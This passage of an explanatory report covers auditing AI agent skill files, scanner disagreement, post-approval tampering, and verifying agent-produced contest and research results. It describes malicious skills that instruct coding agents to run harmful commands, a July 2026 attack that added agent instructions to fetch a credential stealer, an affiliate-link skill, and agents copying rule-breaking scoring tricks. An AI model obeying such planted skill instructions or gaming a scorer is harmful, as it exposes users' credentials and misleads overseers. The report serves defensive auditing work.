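Suppose the scan of `sheet-import` reports one high-severity risk with confidence 0.9, and a runtime test confirms it with confidence 0.95. This takes 15 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 12.8 points off the score. A medium-severity risk with confidence 0.8 and no runtime test takes off another 10 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 4.8. The score is then 82.4, or "caution". A second high-severity risk with the same confidences lowers it to 69.6, or "risky". If a more careful agent refused both high-severity actions, the same files would score 81.7,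 or "caution" again.

One high-severity finding takes at most 15 points off the score, so it can't make a skill "risky" by itself. A skill that reliably uploads the user's private keys would get "caution" if the scan reported this as a single finding, although in practice it would probably match several patterns. But five confirmed low-severity faults can make a skill "risky". An auditor should read the findings before the score, and reject a skill that steals data whatever its score.

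With Codex and GPT-5.4, SkillAudit rated 17 of the 226 skills (7.5%) "risky" and gave 128 a perfect score. A perfect score means only that the static scan found nothing, because SkillAudit then skips the runtime safety tests. The paired runs still produce network and file records for these skills, so an auditor can at least search them for undeclared connections.

Runtime tests of the same findings confirmed 23% with Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, 37% with Codex running GPT-5.1 and 53% with Codex running GPT-5.4. Sonnet 4.6 refused risky actions much more often than the others. With GPT-5.4, the tests confirmed 62% of low-severity risks and 46% of high-severity ones, and the researchers attributed its high overall rate to its ability to complete tasks of all kinds. A capable agent without much caution may therefore be best for these tests, because it is more likely to reach the dangerous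 step.

A skill's usefulness barely predicts its safety. The correlation between pass-rate gain and safety score was only 0.11, so good results on the paired tasks are no reason to skip the safety tests.

### When a risk does not show up

If the agent never performs the dangerous action in a test, the skill may be harmless, but the agent may also have refused, run out of time or never reached the relevant instruction. To tell these cases apart, Zhao, Wang and colleagues put fake credentials in a disposable sandbox, using different ones for each run, and give the agent an ordinary request that should lead it to the suspicious step. If one of the fake credentials then appears in an outgoing request, there is little doubt about which skill sent it and when.

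Zhao, Wang and colleagues use a rule with three outcomes. A finding is confirmed if the agent reaches the suspicious operation and the records show the predicted harm. It is refuted only if the agent demonstrably reaches the operation, the monitoring is complete, and the harm does not follow. Everything else is inconclusive, including refusals, timeouts and gaps in the logs. They do not treat a failure to reproduce the behavior as evidence that the skill is benign, which matches Gao's treatment of crashed test runners.

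*Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, August 2026) shows how wrong a conclusion drawn from untriggered risks could be. The researchers took 471 harmful commands from a public library of security tests and had six models write skill files around them. They gave the resulting 2,826 files to Gemini CLI and Qwen Code, along with a harmless request to build a small web application, and limited each run to 120 seconds.

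The researchers could verify that the harmful command ran in only one of 5,629 completed runs. Counting only verified executions would make the agents look safe in 99.98% of runs. But the agents stated that they would run the command, or had run it, in about 96% of Gemini CLI's runs and 74% of Qwen Code's. Typically, the time limit or the restricted sandbox stopped them before the command could finish. The researchers therefore record the missing executions as "no evidence observed", not as proof that nothing ran. Some agents might not have followed through on their stated intention, so it is unknown how often they would have run the command with more time.

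The agents that left the command alone explicitly recognized the danger in only 2% of all runs. They usually overlooked the command, or mentioned it and went on with the web application, so an agent that ignores a harmful instruction on one task may follow it on the next.

SkillAudit's score handles such cases badly. A skill with one high-severity finding at confidence 0.9 scores 91.9 if nobody tests it. If the agent hardly approaches the suspicious step during a test, the verdict is "likely false positive" and the score rises to at least 97.4, although the test established almost nothing. Under the rule of Zhao, Wang and colleagues, this result would be inconclusive. An auditor using SkillAudit's formula should keep the default of 0.60 unless the logs show that the agent reached the suspicious step.

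The verdicts also depend on the model that reads the logs. Yang, Fu and colleagues took the majority vote of three small models acting as judges. For Qwen Code, one judge counted 94.8% of the runs as successful attacks, another 72.3% and the third 22.4%. Much of the disagreement arose because Qwen Code often mentioned the command without clearly committing to it. A person who labeled a sample without seeing the judges' votes estimated about 71%, close to the majority's 71.6%. SkillAudit uses a single judge, a stronger model than any of these three, but its verdicts still need checking. The best evidence is an event that needs no interpretation, such as a fake key appearing in the network log.

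### What a catalog's scan result means

Most people who install a skill will not test it. They will see a label in a catalog, which usually comes from automated scanners. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues compared three scanners on 67,453 skill versions from ClawHub, the public registry for the OpenClaw agent. The first, VirusTotal, combines results from about 70 antivirus programs and similar services. The second, a static analyzer, searches code and text for suspicious patterns. The third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, uses a model to look for risks in the instructions, such as more permissions than the task requires.

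| Scanner | Skill versions flagged | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 5,225 | 7.75% |
| Static analyzer | 4,434 | 6.57% |
| SkillSpector | 32,856 | 48.71% |
| At least one | 35,600 | 52.8% |
| All three | 468 | 0.69% |

Of the flagged versions, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. For any pair of scanners, at most 10.4% of the versions flagged by either were flagged by both.

The overlap is low partly because VirusTotal flagged far fewer versions than SkillSpector. Even if SkillSpector had flagged every version that VirusTotal did, their overlap could not have exceeded 16%. SkillSpector actually flagged 63% of the versions that VirusTotal flagged and 79% of those that the static analyzer flagged, compared with 49% of all versions. The disagreement between VirusTotal and the static analyzer is more striking, because they flagged similar numbers of versions but their overlap was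 only 6.5%.

Koc and colleagues conclude that the scanners specialize in different kinds of risk. Their main example is the 206 versions that the registry's automated review judged malicious, of which VirusTotal had flagged 72.8% and SkillSpector only 6.8%. However, 192 of the 206 had no SkillSpector result, and SkillSpector had flagged the other 14. The 6.8% therefore seems to reflect missing results rather than a failure to detect malicious skills that SkillSpector had scanned.

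The test by Zhao, Wang and colleagues supports this reading. SkillSpector caught 88% of the 117 malicious skills, averaged over five underlying models. It also flagged about half of the 117 benign ones, roughly the share it flagged on ClawHub. The choice of model affected other scanners too. Tencent's A.I.G classified 88.5% of the skills correctly with Sonnet 4.6 but only 69.7% with GPT-OSS-120B. An audit record should therefore name the scanner, its version and its model.

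A flag from such a scanner is weak evidence that a skill is malicious, because few skills are. Zhao, Wang and colleagues ran their own scanner on 66,157 ClawHub skills and got 2,473 candidates. Runtime tests and manual review confirmed 627 of these as malicious, just under 1% of all the skills scanned. If 1% of skills are malicious, and a scanner flags 88% of those and half of the rest, fewer than 2% of the skills it flags are malicious. A clean result from the same scanner lowers the chance that a skill is malicious from 1% to about 0.2%. The true share of malicious skills is uncertain, because the researchers reviewed only the candidates, and two publishers accounted for 88% of the confirmed cases.

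SkillSpector's flags show users what access they are granting and are not meant as accusations. Koc and colleagues describe a ClawHub skill that copies meeting notes to local files using the user's existing login. It received the highest possible risk score, but the registry's review rated it clean because the skill's behavior is openly disclosed. A scanner cannot decide whether that access is acceptable, because that depends on the user.

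The registry's verdicts also came from a model, so the data can show how often the scanners disagree but not which was right. Some publishers also design their skills to avoid detection, so a clean scan is less reassuring when the publisher is unknown. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) warns that presenting scanned skills as vetted in a catalog overstates what a scan can support. A label such as "VirusTotal found no known malware in this version on May 31" would be more accurate than "safe".

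Scanners also tend to examine skills one at a time. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) gives the example of one skill that collects sensitive files in a folder and another that uploads the folder's contents as part of a support request. Each might be acceptable alone. An auditor therefore needs a list of the skills already installed, and should check whether the new skill reads files that another writes, or writes files that another reads.

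### Changes after approval

Even a thorough audit covers only the files the auditor examined. An attacker exploited this in July 2026 on skills.sh, Vercel's public skill directory, according to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*. The attacker copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular tool, into an account with a similar name. The skill files were still exact copies when installations began on July 5. On July 11, the attacker added an installation guide with instructions for agents to download and run a program that stole credentials.

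An audit on July 5 would have found nothing wrong with the skill files, and the listing kept its name and growing installation count after the change. By August 2, the directory showed more than 1.7 million installations for the family of skills. These counts do not represent separate users, and nobody knows how many people the attack affected. The same attacker also uploaded two malicious packages to PyPI, the main registry for Python software, where one was spotted in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills remained available for three weeks. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report, but copies may remain on users' machines and in other repositories.

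Developers often alter copied skills for innocent reasons too. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) studied how developers adapt skills they have copied into their own projects. Nearly half of the customized skills had changes to the knowledge or resources they provide. Developers also removed settings specific to one agent and added their own checks. Each change gives the skill a new hash, so the original audit no longer automatically applies.

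A hash can't distinguish a corrected typo from a new command that deletes files. *The Decomposition Is the Fingerprint* (2026) proposes a fingerprint of at most 120 bytes that stays similar when the parts of a skill are similar. An auditor could use it to find the approved version a copy came from, then read only the differences. The fingerprint isn't useful for approving the copy, though, because one harmful line may hardly change it.

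A small edit to a skill can have a large effect on an agent's behavior. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) found that revisions mostly change a skill's rules, and that a new rule changes agents' behavior mainly when it names a command or path the old version did not mention. An auditor reviewing a revision should therefore look first for new commands, paths and addresses.

A skill's behavior can also change while its files stay the same, if it downloads content each time an agent uses it. In another investigation, Unit 42 describes a ClawHub skill called money-radar, which offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Before answering any question, the agent had to fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server and recommend them using links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations without changing the installed files,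 so the skill's hash would still match.

The auditor can detect such downloads in the network log of the paired runs. If the downloaded content matters to the result, the auditor should save a copy and its hash, and ask the publisher to include the content in the skill. If that isn't possible, for example because the skill needs current prices, the auditor should state in the report that the approval does not cover the downloaded content. Unit 42 also recommends comparing a skill's network connections with its documentation after installation, which would reveal a server added since the audit.

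### Pinned versions and installed files

Pinning a skill means recording the exact version that somebody approved, usually in a lock file. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes a lock file with a SHA-256 hash for each installed skill, similar to the ones programmers already use for software packages. If the hash of the installed files differs from the recorded one, either the files or the lock file has changed. The cause may be an attack, or a developer may have edited the skill and forgotten to update the lock file.

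A recorded hash offers protection only if a program recalculates it from the installed files. mysticmind's *lock files*, the documentation of a skill installer, explains that the project's lock file stores a hash of the installed folder and suggests using it in automated checks. The installer's update command also reads a lock file, but it looks for new versions at the source, so it could miss edits to the installed copy.

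Tools also differ in what their lock files record. The Vercel skills tool's documentation, *lock files*, describes a project file that records each skill's source and a computed hash. Astro's *lockfile* describes a file that records each skill's source, its commit and a label, either "pin" or "auto". In its example, a skill from a local folder is labelled "pin" but has no commit, so the file has nothing to compare the installed copy against. An auditor should check that every entry has a hash or commit before relying on a lock file.

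The skill should be checked at the start of every session against a hash stored where the agent can't change it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes preventing an agent from changing a skill during a session without a person's approval. The system would log every attempted change with the hashes before and after, and an approved edit would create a new skill that must be verified before the next session.

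### When the audit expires

An audit of a skill covers one set of files, one agent configuration and one state of the outside services the skill depends on. It should expire when any of these changes, and no later than a date the auditor sets in advance. The date is necessary because users can't see some changes. For instance, a provider may update a model without changing its name, and antivirus programs may start to flag a file they previously passed.

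Expiry need not mean starting again from nothing. The auditor can keep the results that the change could not have affected.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Instructions in SKILL.md or a file to which it refers | Static scan, paired runs and runtime safety tests |
| A script in the skill | The script's own tests, the scan and the runtime tests; the paired runs if its output differs |
| A comment or badge that has no effect on the work | Read the difference and record the new hash |
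| The model or harness | Paired runs and runtime tests; the scan of the files still applies |
| The agent's permissions, or another installed skill | Runtime tests, and the check for risky combinations |
| An outside service or downloaded content | The tasks that use it, and the network comparison |
| Only the expiry date has passed | A new scan with current scanners, and a few of the paired runs |

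*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) helps distinguish changes that matter from those that don't by separating values a skill relies on, such as an address, a required package version or the name of a data field, from values that appear only in comments or examples. This distinction is less safe for text in SKILL.md, because an agent may treat an example as an instruction. When in doubt, the auditor should repeat the tests.

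Repeating the paired runs is practical for most skills. At the average times in SkillAudit's main configuration, three pairs of runs take about 16 minutes, and ten repetitions of each pair take less than three hours. Writing good tasks takes longer, but the auditor can reuse them as long as the skill's purpose stays the same and its publisher has not seen them.

For `sheet-import`, the record might read: "Approved for the folder with hash `4d90`, in Claude Code with Fable 5.2, with no other skills and no network access except to the publisher's list of spreadsheet formats, until March 1." Suppose the publisher adds a sentence in January telling agents to save a copy of each spreadsheet in a shared folder. The hash no longer matches at the start of the next session, so the harness refuses to load the skill. The auditor reads the diff and sees that the new sentence contradicts the claim that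 the agent writes only to the output folder. The auditor can reject the update without a paired run, and the owner can keep using the earlier version, `4d90`, which is still approved.

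## Checking results from open contests and shared research platforms

The owner of a single skill can decide how much to spend on checking it. Checking is harder for open contests and research platforms because anyone may submit, agents make new entries easy to produce, and someone other than the entrant has to pay for the check. The cost of checking everything rises with the number of entries. Skipping checks saves money, but other participants may then build on false results. Organizers can also make entry harder, which reduces the number of entries but excludes some people.

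### What happened in Parameter Golf

OpenAI's Parameter Golf, the contest with the statistical rule for small gains, ran from March 18 to April 30, 2026. Entrants trained a language model on a fixed collection of web text for at most ten minutes on eight Nvidia H100 data center chips. The model and its code had to fit in 16 megabytes. Entrants submitted their work as pull requests, which are public proposals to add files to a repository. The leaderboard ranked entries by bits per byte, where lower is better.

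OpenAI received more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants, and the vast majority of submitters mentioned using coding agents. Sometimes hundreds of entries arrived in a day, too many for staff to read while keeping the leaderboard up to date, so they built a triage bot on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to flag entries for human review. Staff independently reproduced only the entries on the record leaderboard.

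Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Parameter Golf*, found scores for 1,478 entries. OpenAI had verified 61 of these (4%), so most scores remained the entrants' own claims. They excluded 48 scores below 0.9 because the text used for scoring had probably leaked into those models.

Unverified scores can mislead even careful researchers. Paudel and Sheshappanavar conclude that n-gram backoff, which mixes the model's predictions with counts of short sequences in the text, clearly helped even strong entries. Among the 429 entries that scored below 1.10 (lower is better), those with the technique were better by 0.080 on average, so their average must have been below 1.02. The best score OpenAI accepted was about 1.057, so the conclusion depends on scores that OpenAI never verified. Maio, a self-funded entrant, also reports in *Return to the Competition* that the organizers banned n-gram caching,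 a closely related technique, on March 27.

OpenAI found that when an entry outside the rules scored unusually well, other agents sometimes copied its idea. Maio describes a technique called SLOT that spread this way while it was unclear whether the rules allowed it. SLOT leaves the trained model unchanged but tunes a small set of corrections during scoring. The standard version tunes them on the same words it then scores. With SLOT, Maio's score improved from 1.1229 to 0.9462, and later to 0.7406. Another participant copied the code, compressed the model better and reached 0.7271.

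After somebody questioned the technique, Maio let the corrections learn only from text that the program had already scored. The result was 1.1775, slightly worse than the 1.1602 the model achieved without any corrections. (Maio calls this a small improvement, but the numbers show the opposite.)

A re-run would have confirmed the score of 0.7406, because the code does produce it. To find the fault, an auditor has to read how the program scores text or use a test that another participant had already applied. The test changes one of the words to be scored and checks whether this affects predictions that should not depend on that word. It needs no new training, so a contest could run it on every entry.

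Participants also corrected the organizers. For the last leaderboard update, cocohearts (2026) scanned 192 entries with several Codex graders and proposed adding four (*Update leaderboard with May 1 audited rows*). A participant noticed that the log of one began with "train_shards: 1499", although the standard data set has only 80 training shards. This indicated that the entrant had prepared the data with a default setting that held back only 10,000 documents from training. The contest scored models on 50,000 documents, so this model had trained on 80% of them. The audit had excluded another entry for the same fault but missed this one, which cocohearts then removed.

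A dispute about the winning entry was harder to settle. Its author published the code just before the deadline but added the logs and scores afterwards. The author also filed the entry as one of six variants and later closed the other five. Another participant objected that anyone could file many variants at the deadline and keep whichever did best. The author replied that the six combined known settings with two earlier entries, which left too few options to find a winner by luck. The organizers accepted the entry.

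Picking the best of six variants can mislead when margins are small. Suppose the variants are equally good, each gets three runs, and single runs vary by 0.002 nats, as in the earlier example. The best of the six will look about 0.0015 nats better than the average. The organizers had accepted a record in April for a gain of that size. A contest could avoid the problem by making entrants name their main entry before the deadline, or by re-running the winner with new seeds.

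### The cost of re-running every entry

Re-training 2,000 entries once, with eight GPUs for ten minutes each, takes 2,000 × 8 × 10/60, or about 2,667 GPU-hours, and five runs of each take about 13,300. At the $21.52 an hour that Maio paid for eight H100s, one round would cost about $7,200 and five about $36,000. These figures exclude scoring time. One participant put a complete run at more than 20 minutes, so a more realistic figure for five rounds is at least $72,000.

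This is a lot of money for a volunteer project, but little compared with the $1 million in computing time that the cloud company Runpod sponsored for the contest. Reading the code was probably a bigger obstacle. At half an hour per entry, 2,000 entries would take one person 1,000 hours. Without that work, a technique like SLOT can easily go unnoticed.

Re-running only the entries that claim a record is much cheaper. Five training runs for each of the 61 verified entries would take about 407 GPU-hours and cost about $1,100. The organizers would also have to pay for re-runs of record claims that turned out to be false.

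The re-runs also need comparable machines. Maio rented computers with the same GPU name and software in three countries. One training step took 91 milliseconds on the machine in India and 216 on the one in Japan. In ten minutes, the faster machine completes about 6,600 steps and the slower one about 2,800, so an organizer who re-ran an honest entry from the faster machine on the slower one would get a much worse score.

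A quick speed test may not prevent this, because another machine slowed from 94 to 122 milliseconds after 1,500 steps. A safer method is to train for the number of steps in the entrant's log, compare the scores, and check the ten-minute limit separately on a machine known to be fast.

### How other platforms divide the work

Other platforms make different people responsible for checking results. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, which gives agents open mathematical problems. On autoresearch@home (austinbaggio, *Autoresearch_at_home*, 2026), volunteers' agents try to improve a small language model on the volunteers' own GPUs.

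*MACC* (Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima, 2026) proposes a research contest that would reward agents for repeating each other's work. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes ClawdLab, a platform that gives agents fixed roles in laboratories. *BOINC* (Anderson, 2019), written by the system's creator, explains how a much older platform sends scientific computing jobs to volunteers' computers.

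| Platform | Who checks | What entry costs | What work it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter Golf | Organizers, with help from a bot and other entrants | About $3.60 per training run, and published code | Record attempts that need more than ten minutes or 16 MB |
| EinsteinArena | The platform, using a public program | A short calculation at registration | Problems without a quick, objective test |
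| autoresearch@home | Anyone who chooses to repeat a run | A GPU, an agent and an email check | Experiments too large for a volunteer's GPU |
| MACC (proposal) | Other participants, for a reward | Not yet decided | Work too expensive for others to repeat |
| ClawdLab | The head of each lab, followed by a vote | Outside agents cannot join yet | Claims that no available tool can test |
| BOINC | A second volunteer's computer | An ordinary computer or phone | Jobs with extreme memory or data needs |

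EinsteinArena can check every submission because the submission contains all the evidence. One of its problems is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions without overlapping. An agent submits the positions, and a program measures the overlap between every pair of spheres. For 594 spheres this means 176,121 comparisons, which is far less work than finding the positions. The validity of a result doesn't depend on who found it or how many attempts failed, so agents don't have to disclose who owns them. By May 2026 agents had beaten the best known results on 11 problems. On the sphere problem, they raised the number of spheres from 593 to 604.

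Agents can download the checking program and test their solutions before submitting, which saves the platform work. They also expose the program's weaknesses by optimizing so hard against it. In the sphere problem, one agent reduced the measured overlap to about 10⁻⁵⁰. Spheres that overlap at all do not count, but ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits and can't reliably tell such a small overlap from zero. Bianchi and colleagues had to raise the program's precision to 80 digits. The agent then found exact whole-number coordinates, which removed any doubt about whether the spheres overlapped.

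Results from autoresearch@home take little compute to check. hanclinto, in *Comment on*, welcomes the argument that anyone can reproduce a five-minute training run from its published code. According to BestHub's *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents, 2,300 Experiments and Ten Pre‑training Insights*, 81 agents ran 2,300 experiments. Repeating them all at five minutes each would take about 190 GPU-hours.

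The project's description does not require anyone to repeat a result before it becomes the new starting point for every agent. One agent ran the same training with 100 random seeds, and the results varied by about 0.002 bits per byte, so BestHub warns that many of the reported gains may be noise. Five runs with new seeds would take 25 minutes and would prevent many false gains from being accepted.

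If one agent reproduced another's result under the same conditions, MACC would reward both, which would give the original submitter a reason to document the work properly. Oyama and colleagues have not tested the idea, and they warn that the two agents might collude.

If accounts are free, the agent that submits a result and the agent that reproduces it can belong to the same person. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, about 17,000 people controlled 1.5 million registered agents, according to security researchers whom Weidener and colleagues cite. The platform should therefore randomly choose who reproduces a result. Someone who controlled 10% of the accounts would then be assigned to check their own result only one time in ten.

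In ClawdLab, each member's role limits what it can do. For example, a scout may only review literature, and a critic may only criticize finished work. Only the lab's principal investigator can call a vote, and is supposed to check the evidence with outside tools first, such as a proof checker for a mathematical proof. At least half the lab, and no fewer than two members, must then vote.

Weidener and colleagues argue that somebody who added fake agents would only increase the lab's research capacity, because votes can't replace tool results. This seems too optimistic, since fake agents could produce more work than the principal investigator can check. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest principal investigator could accept work without evidence. Outsiders could detect this from the public records, but only if somebody reads them. The design is still untested against hostile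 outsiders, because the platform does not admit outside agents.

### What volunteer computing learned from duplicating jobs

Volunteer computing projects have accepted results from strangers' machines since the 1990s. BOINC normally sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the result if their answers agree. If the answers disagree, it sends the job to a third computer, and continues until enough results match or it reaches a limit. Einstein@Home, which searches for pulsars, required three results per job in its first year and two after that. According to *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013), the matching results must come from computers with different owners.

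Each BOINC project can set its own tolerance for rounding differences. In many physical simulations, these differences grow until the results no longer resemble each other. For these simulations, BOINC can send all copies of a job to computers of the same type.

Running every job twice halves the useful capacity. *SETI@home* (2025), an account of the search for radio signals from other civilizations, describes a method that duplicates less work. Computers that returned several verified results in a row gradually became exempt from duplication, but still received random checks. A computer that failed a check lost its trusted status until it had returned more valid results. In BOINC's general version of this method, the chance of a check falls towards zero as a computer returns more good results in a row. Anderson reports that this keeps the error rate low even with malicious volunteers.

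These methods transfer only partly to research by agents. In volunteer computing, the project normally supplies both the program and the input, so two matching results are strong evidence of a correct answer. In a contest, the entrant writes the program, and running a SLOT entry again would only reproduce its invalid score. An entrant's past reliability also means less when one result can be worth far more than the others, because the entrant could submit honest minor results for weeks and then a false record-breaking one. Contests can reasonably check reliable entrants' routine results less often, but they should still check every result that wins something.

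The people who repeat the work may cheat too. Anderson points out that if a calculation nearly always gives the same answer, a volunteer can return that answer without doing the calculation. *Verifying Outsourced Computation in an Edge Computing Marketplace* (2022) gives the example of two programs that are supposed to look for objects in images but always report "no object". Their results will match even if their owners have had no contact.

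Someone paid to repeat agents' experiments could report "reproduced" without running them and usually be right. BOINC projects can guard against this kind of shortcut by requiring extra output that depends on the intermediate steps. A contest could assign a new random seed for the repeat run and compare the first few hundred training losses with those from a short run of its own.

### When spot checks deter false claims

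If a platform can't check everything, it can check a random sample and punish false claims. Suppose a participant considers submitting a claim that they know is false. They gain G if nobody checks it and lose L if somebody does. If the platform checks each claim with probability p, the participant's average result is

(1 − p) × G − p × L.

The false claim does not pay if this is negative, which means that

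p > G / (G + L).

| Loss if caught | Share of claims the platform must check |
|---|---|
| Nine times the gain | More than 10% |
| Equal to the gain | More than 50% |
| A quarter of the gain | More than 80% |
| Nothing | All of them |

*Efficient Query Verification on Outsourced Data* (2012) uses a similar model for companies that pay others to search their data. A server that cheats is fined with probability α and otherwise keeps its payment. With a suitable contract, servers do best by working honestly, and the customer pays only 1 + α times the price of a single computation.

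The formula works only if the participant suffers the loss. Exclusion is a serious loss for a researcher with a known name, but not for somebody who can open a new account in a minute. When replacement accounts are free, L falls towards zero, and the platform has to check every claim that earns a reward or make it harder to enter. If it checks only 80% of claims, somebody who submits ten false ones from ten accounts has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of getting at least one past the checks.

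A refundable deposit can give participants something to lose if they are caught cheating. If a false claim is worth $1,000, the platform can deter cheating by checking just over 10% of claims with a $9,000 deposit, or just over 50% with a $1,000 deposit. *Verifying Outsourced Computation in an Edge Computing Marketplace* proposes a deposit because a cheat who has already paid can't avoid the fine.

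An entry fee is less effective because entrants pay it whether or not they cheat. The condition becomes p > 1 − fee/G, so with a $100 fee the platform still has to check more than 90% of claims.

EinsteinArena requires agents to solve a small computational puzzle to register. The server sends a random value, and the agent has to find a number that, combined with it, gives a SHA-256 hash beginning with k zero bits. With k = 20, this takes about a million attempts on average, but the server can verify the answer by computing one hash. Registering huge numbers of accounts therefore takes a lot of computation. The puzzle would hardly deter a single false claim, but the platform doesn't depend on deterrence because it checks every submission.

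The calculation assumes that participants know p, can't predict which claims the platform will check, and care only about their average result. It also assumes that checks always detect false claims. If checks detect only a share d of false claims, p × d has to exceed G / (G + L). If L is nine times G and d is 50%, the platform must check more than 20% of claims instead of more than 10%. If L is a quarter of G and d is 70%, even checking every claim is not enough.

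A further assumption is that checks never reject a true claim. With a $9,000 deposit, a 10% chance of a check and a 5% chance that it is wrong, an honest entrant loses $45 per entry on average. Few people without substantial savings would risk $9,000 on those terms. A platform with large penalties therefore needs an appeal process, and shouldn't punish anyone for a check it couldn't run.

Deterrence also has little effect on mistakes. Agents often overstate results they did obtain, and the person who submits the work may not know it is wrong. That person isn't weighing G against L, so checking 10% of claims would leave about 90% of these errors undetected. This is a strong reason to run quick automatic checks on every entry, even if penalties deter most fraud.

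### Who the rules shut out

Rules that make results easier to check also exclude people, though none of these platforms has measured how many. Parameter Golf required everyone on the record track to use the same expensive hardware, because faster hardware can do more computation within the ten-minute limit. Maio spent about $80 in one afternoon and ran out of money twice during the contest.

The contest terms excluded other people for legal reasons. OpenAI admitted only adults from countries where it offers its API, and excluded Argentina, Brazil and places under sanctions. Entrants needed a GitHub account and had to publish their code under an open license, which ruled out anyone whose employer wanted to keep the code private. The terms also barred submissions "generated by a macro, bot, or other automated means". OpenAI evidently did not apply this rule to code written with agents, since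 most entrants used them.

Sponsored computing time helped, but participants used only about a quarter of the $1 million headline amount. Runpod's *OpenAI Parameter Golf* reports that participants could apply for credits of $25, $500 or $1,000. They redeemed about 2,700 of 5,100 codes and used $249,550 in credits.

Runpod also reports that codes arrived within two to three minutes, but Maio applied twice, heard nothing, and gave up six days before credits arrived on April 2. Both accounts could be true if approving an application took much longer than sending the code. Re-running every entry five times would have used about a tenth of the unused credits, so sponsors should consider reserving part of their money for checking.

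Identity checks make it harder to replace a banned account, but an email check like autoresearch@home's does little, because one person can have many addresses. Official identity documents would work better, but requiring them would disadvantage people who lack them or have good reasons to remain anonymous. The submitter's identity matters much less on a platform that can check every result, as EinsteinArena does.

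Requiring full logs can also keep people out, but some logs are more of a burden than others. The training program writes its own log automatically, with almost no extra work, and one line of such a log revealed the overlap between training and scoring data. An agent's complete conversation reveals much more about its user and usually adds little evidence for a score. Contests should therefore require the training log and ask for the conversation only if the claim is about how the agent worked.

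Quick first checks shorten the wait for everyone. In late March the official leaderboard had not changed for eight days, and Maio could not tell which entries were ahead. OpenAI used a triage bot, and participants built tools that helped others find rule violations before submitting. OpenAI's account gives no error rates for its bot, and the missed data overlap in the final audit suggests that such tools should be used to choose which entries people read first, not to pick winners.

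Parameter Golf also had a track for experimental work that did not have to break a record. Half the entries on its leaderboard beat the contest's baseline score of 1.22, and the best reached 1.12. This track also needed reviewers. In the thread cocohearts started, a participant complained that an entry accepted more than a month earlier had still not appeared on the leaderboard.

A platform could publish results immediately if it marked each score as "self-reported", "re-run by another participant" or "verified by the organizers". Paudel and Sheshappanavar had to sort 1,810 entries by the source of their scores after the contest ended. With labels from the start, agents could have seen which results were unchecked before copying them.

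## Deciding who may contribute code to an open project

Parameter Golf could rank its entries by a score, but an open-source project has no single number for deciding whether to accept a change. A change can pass every test and still add a feature that nobody wants to maintain. The project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, have to decide, so their time limits how much outside work the project can take. Producing a pull request takes much less effort with agents, but as GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* points out, reviewing one takes as much as before.

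Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, collected 1,786 pull requests that maintainers of popular projects had marked as "slop", meaning low-quality generated work. Some of the maintainers' reasons are easy to check by machine, such as the failure of 42 requests to build. But re-running the tests would not have exposed other problems: 92 requests seemed pointless to the maintainer, 76 duplicated another open request, and 46 fixed faults that never occur or added features nobody had discussed.

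Review can also have benefits that a score doesn't capture. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) describes it as an investment under uncertainty, because a newcomer whose first patch is weak may later help run the project. The effort behind that patch used to be a sign that its author was worth teaching. Now that an agent can write the patch, the description and the replies to reviewers, maintainers can infer much less about the person who sent them.

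Automating part of the review doesn't necessarily save time. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted GitHub Copilot's reviewer, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and about 14% more comments on each.

### Seven ways to limit outside requests

The options below run from the least to the most restrictive, and a project can combine several of them.

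| Option | What it checks | Cost to an honest newcomer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required disclosure | Whether the contributor admits using AI | A sentence, and perhaps a less friendly reading | Silence and false statements |
| Required evidence of testing | Whether the contributor supplies a log or screenshot | Learning how the project tests its code | Invented or irrelevant evidence |
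| Automatic re-run | Whether the project's own checks pass | Waiting, and failures that are hard to interpret | Whether anyone wants the change |
| Cap on open requests | How many requests one account has waiting | A delay before the next contribution | People who send one request to each of many projects |
| Vouching | Whether a member trusts the person | Finding a member who will vouch | Poor work by trusted people, and stolen accounts |
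| Collaborators only | Whether the account has write access | No way to propose code without an invitation | Good fixes from strangers |
| No outside requests | Nothing, because no request arrives | Only reports, or a separate copy of the project | All outside code, good or bad |

These options mainly limit the volume of contributions. *Tighter limits on outside contributions to open source projects* (Chiang, 2026) argues that they are a poor defense against deliberate attacks, because the malicious releases in the xz backdoor and Shai-Hulud worm attacks came from accounts that were already trusted.

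**Disclosure** takes little effort and is popular. In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) surveyed 229 open-source practitioners, and 63% said they were likely to require it. Raskin and colleagues examined requests that maintainers had objected to. Only 13.9% of these disclosed AI use from the start, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked, but the figures don't show how often contributors of good work disclose. Records of authorship can't settle whether AI was used either, because they don't prove that a person wrote the lines not attributed to AI.

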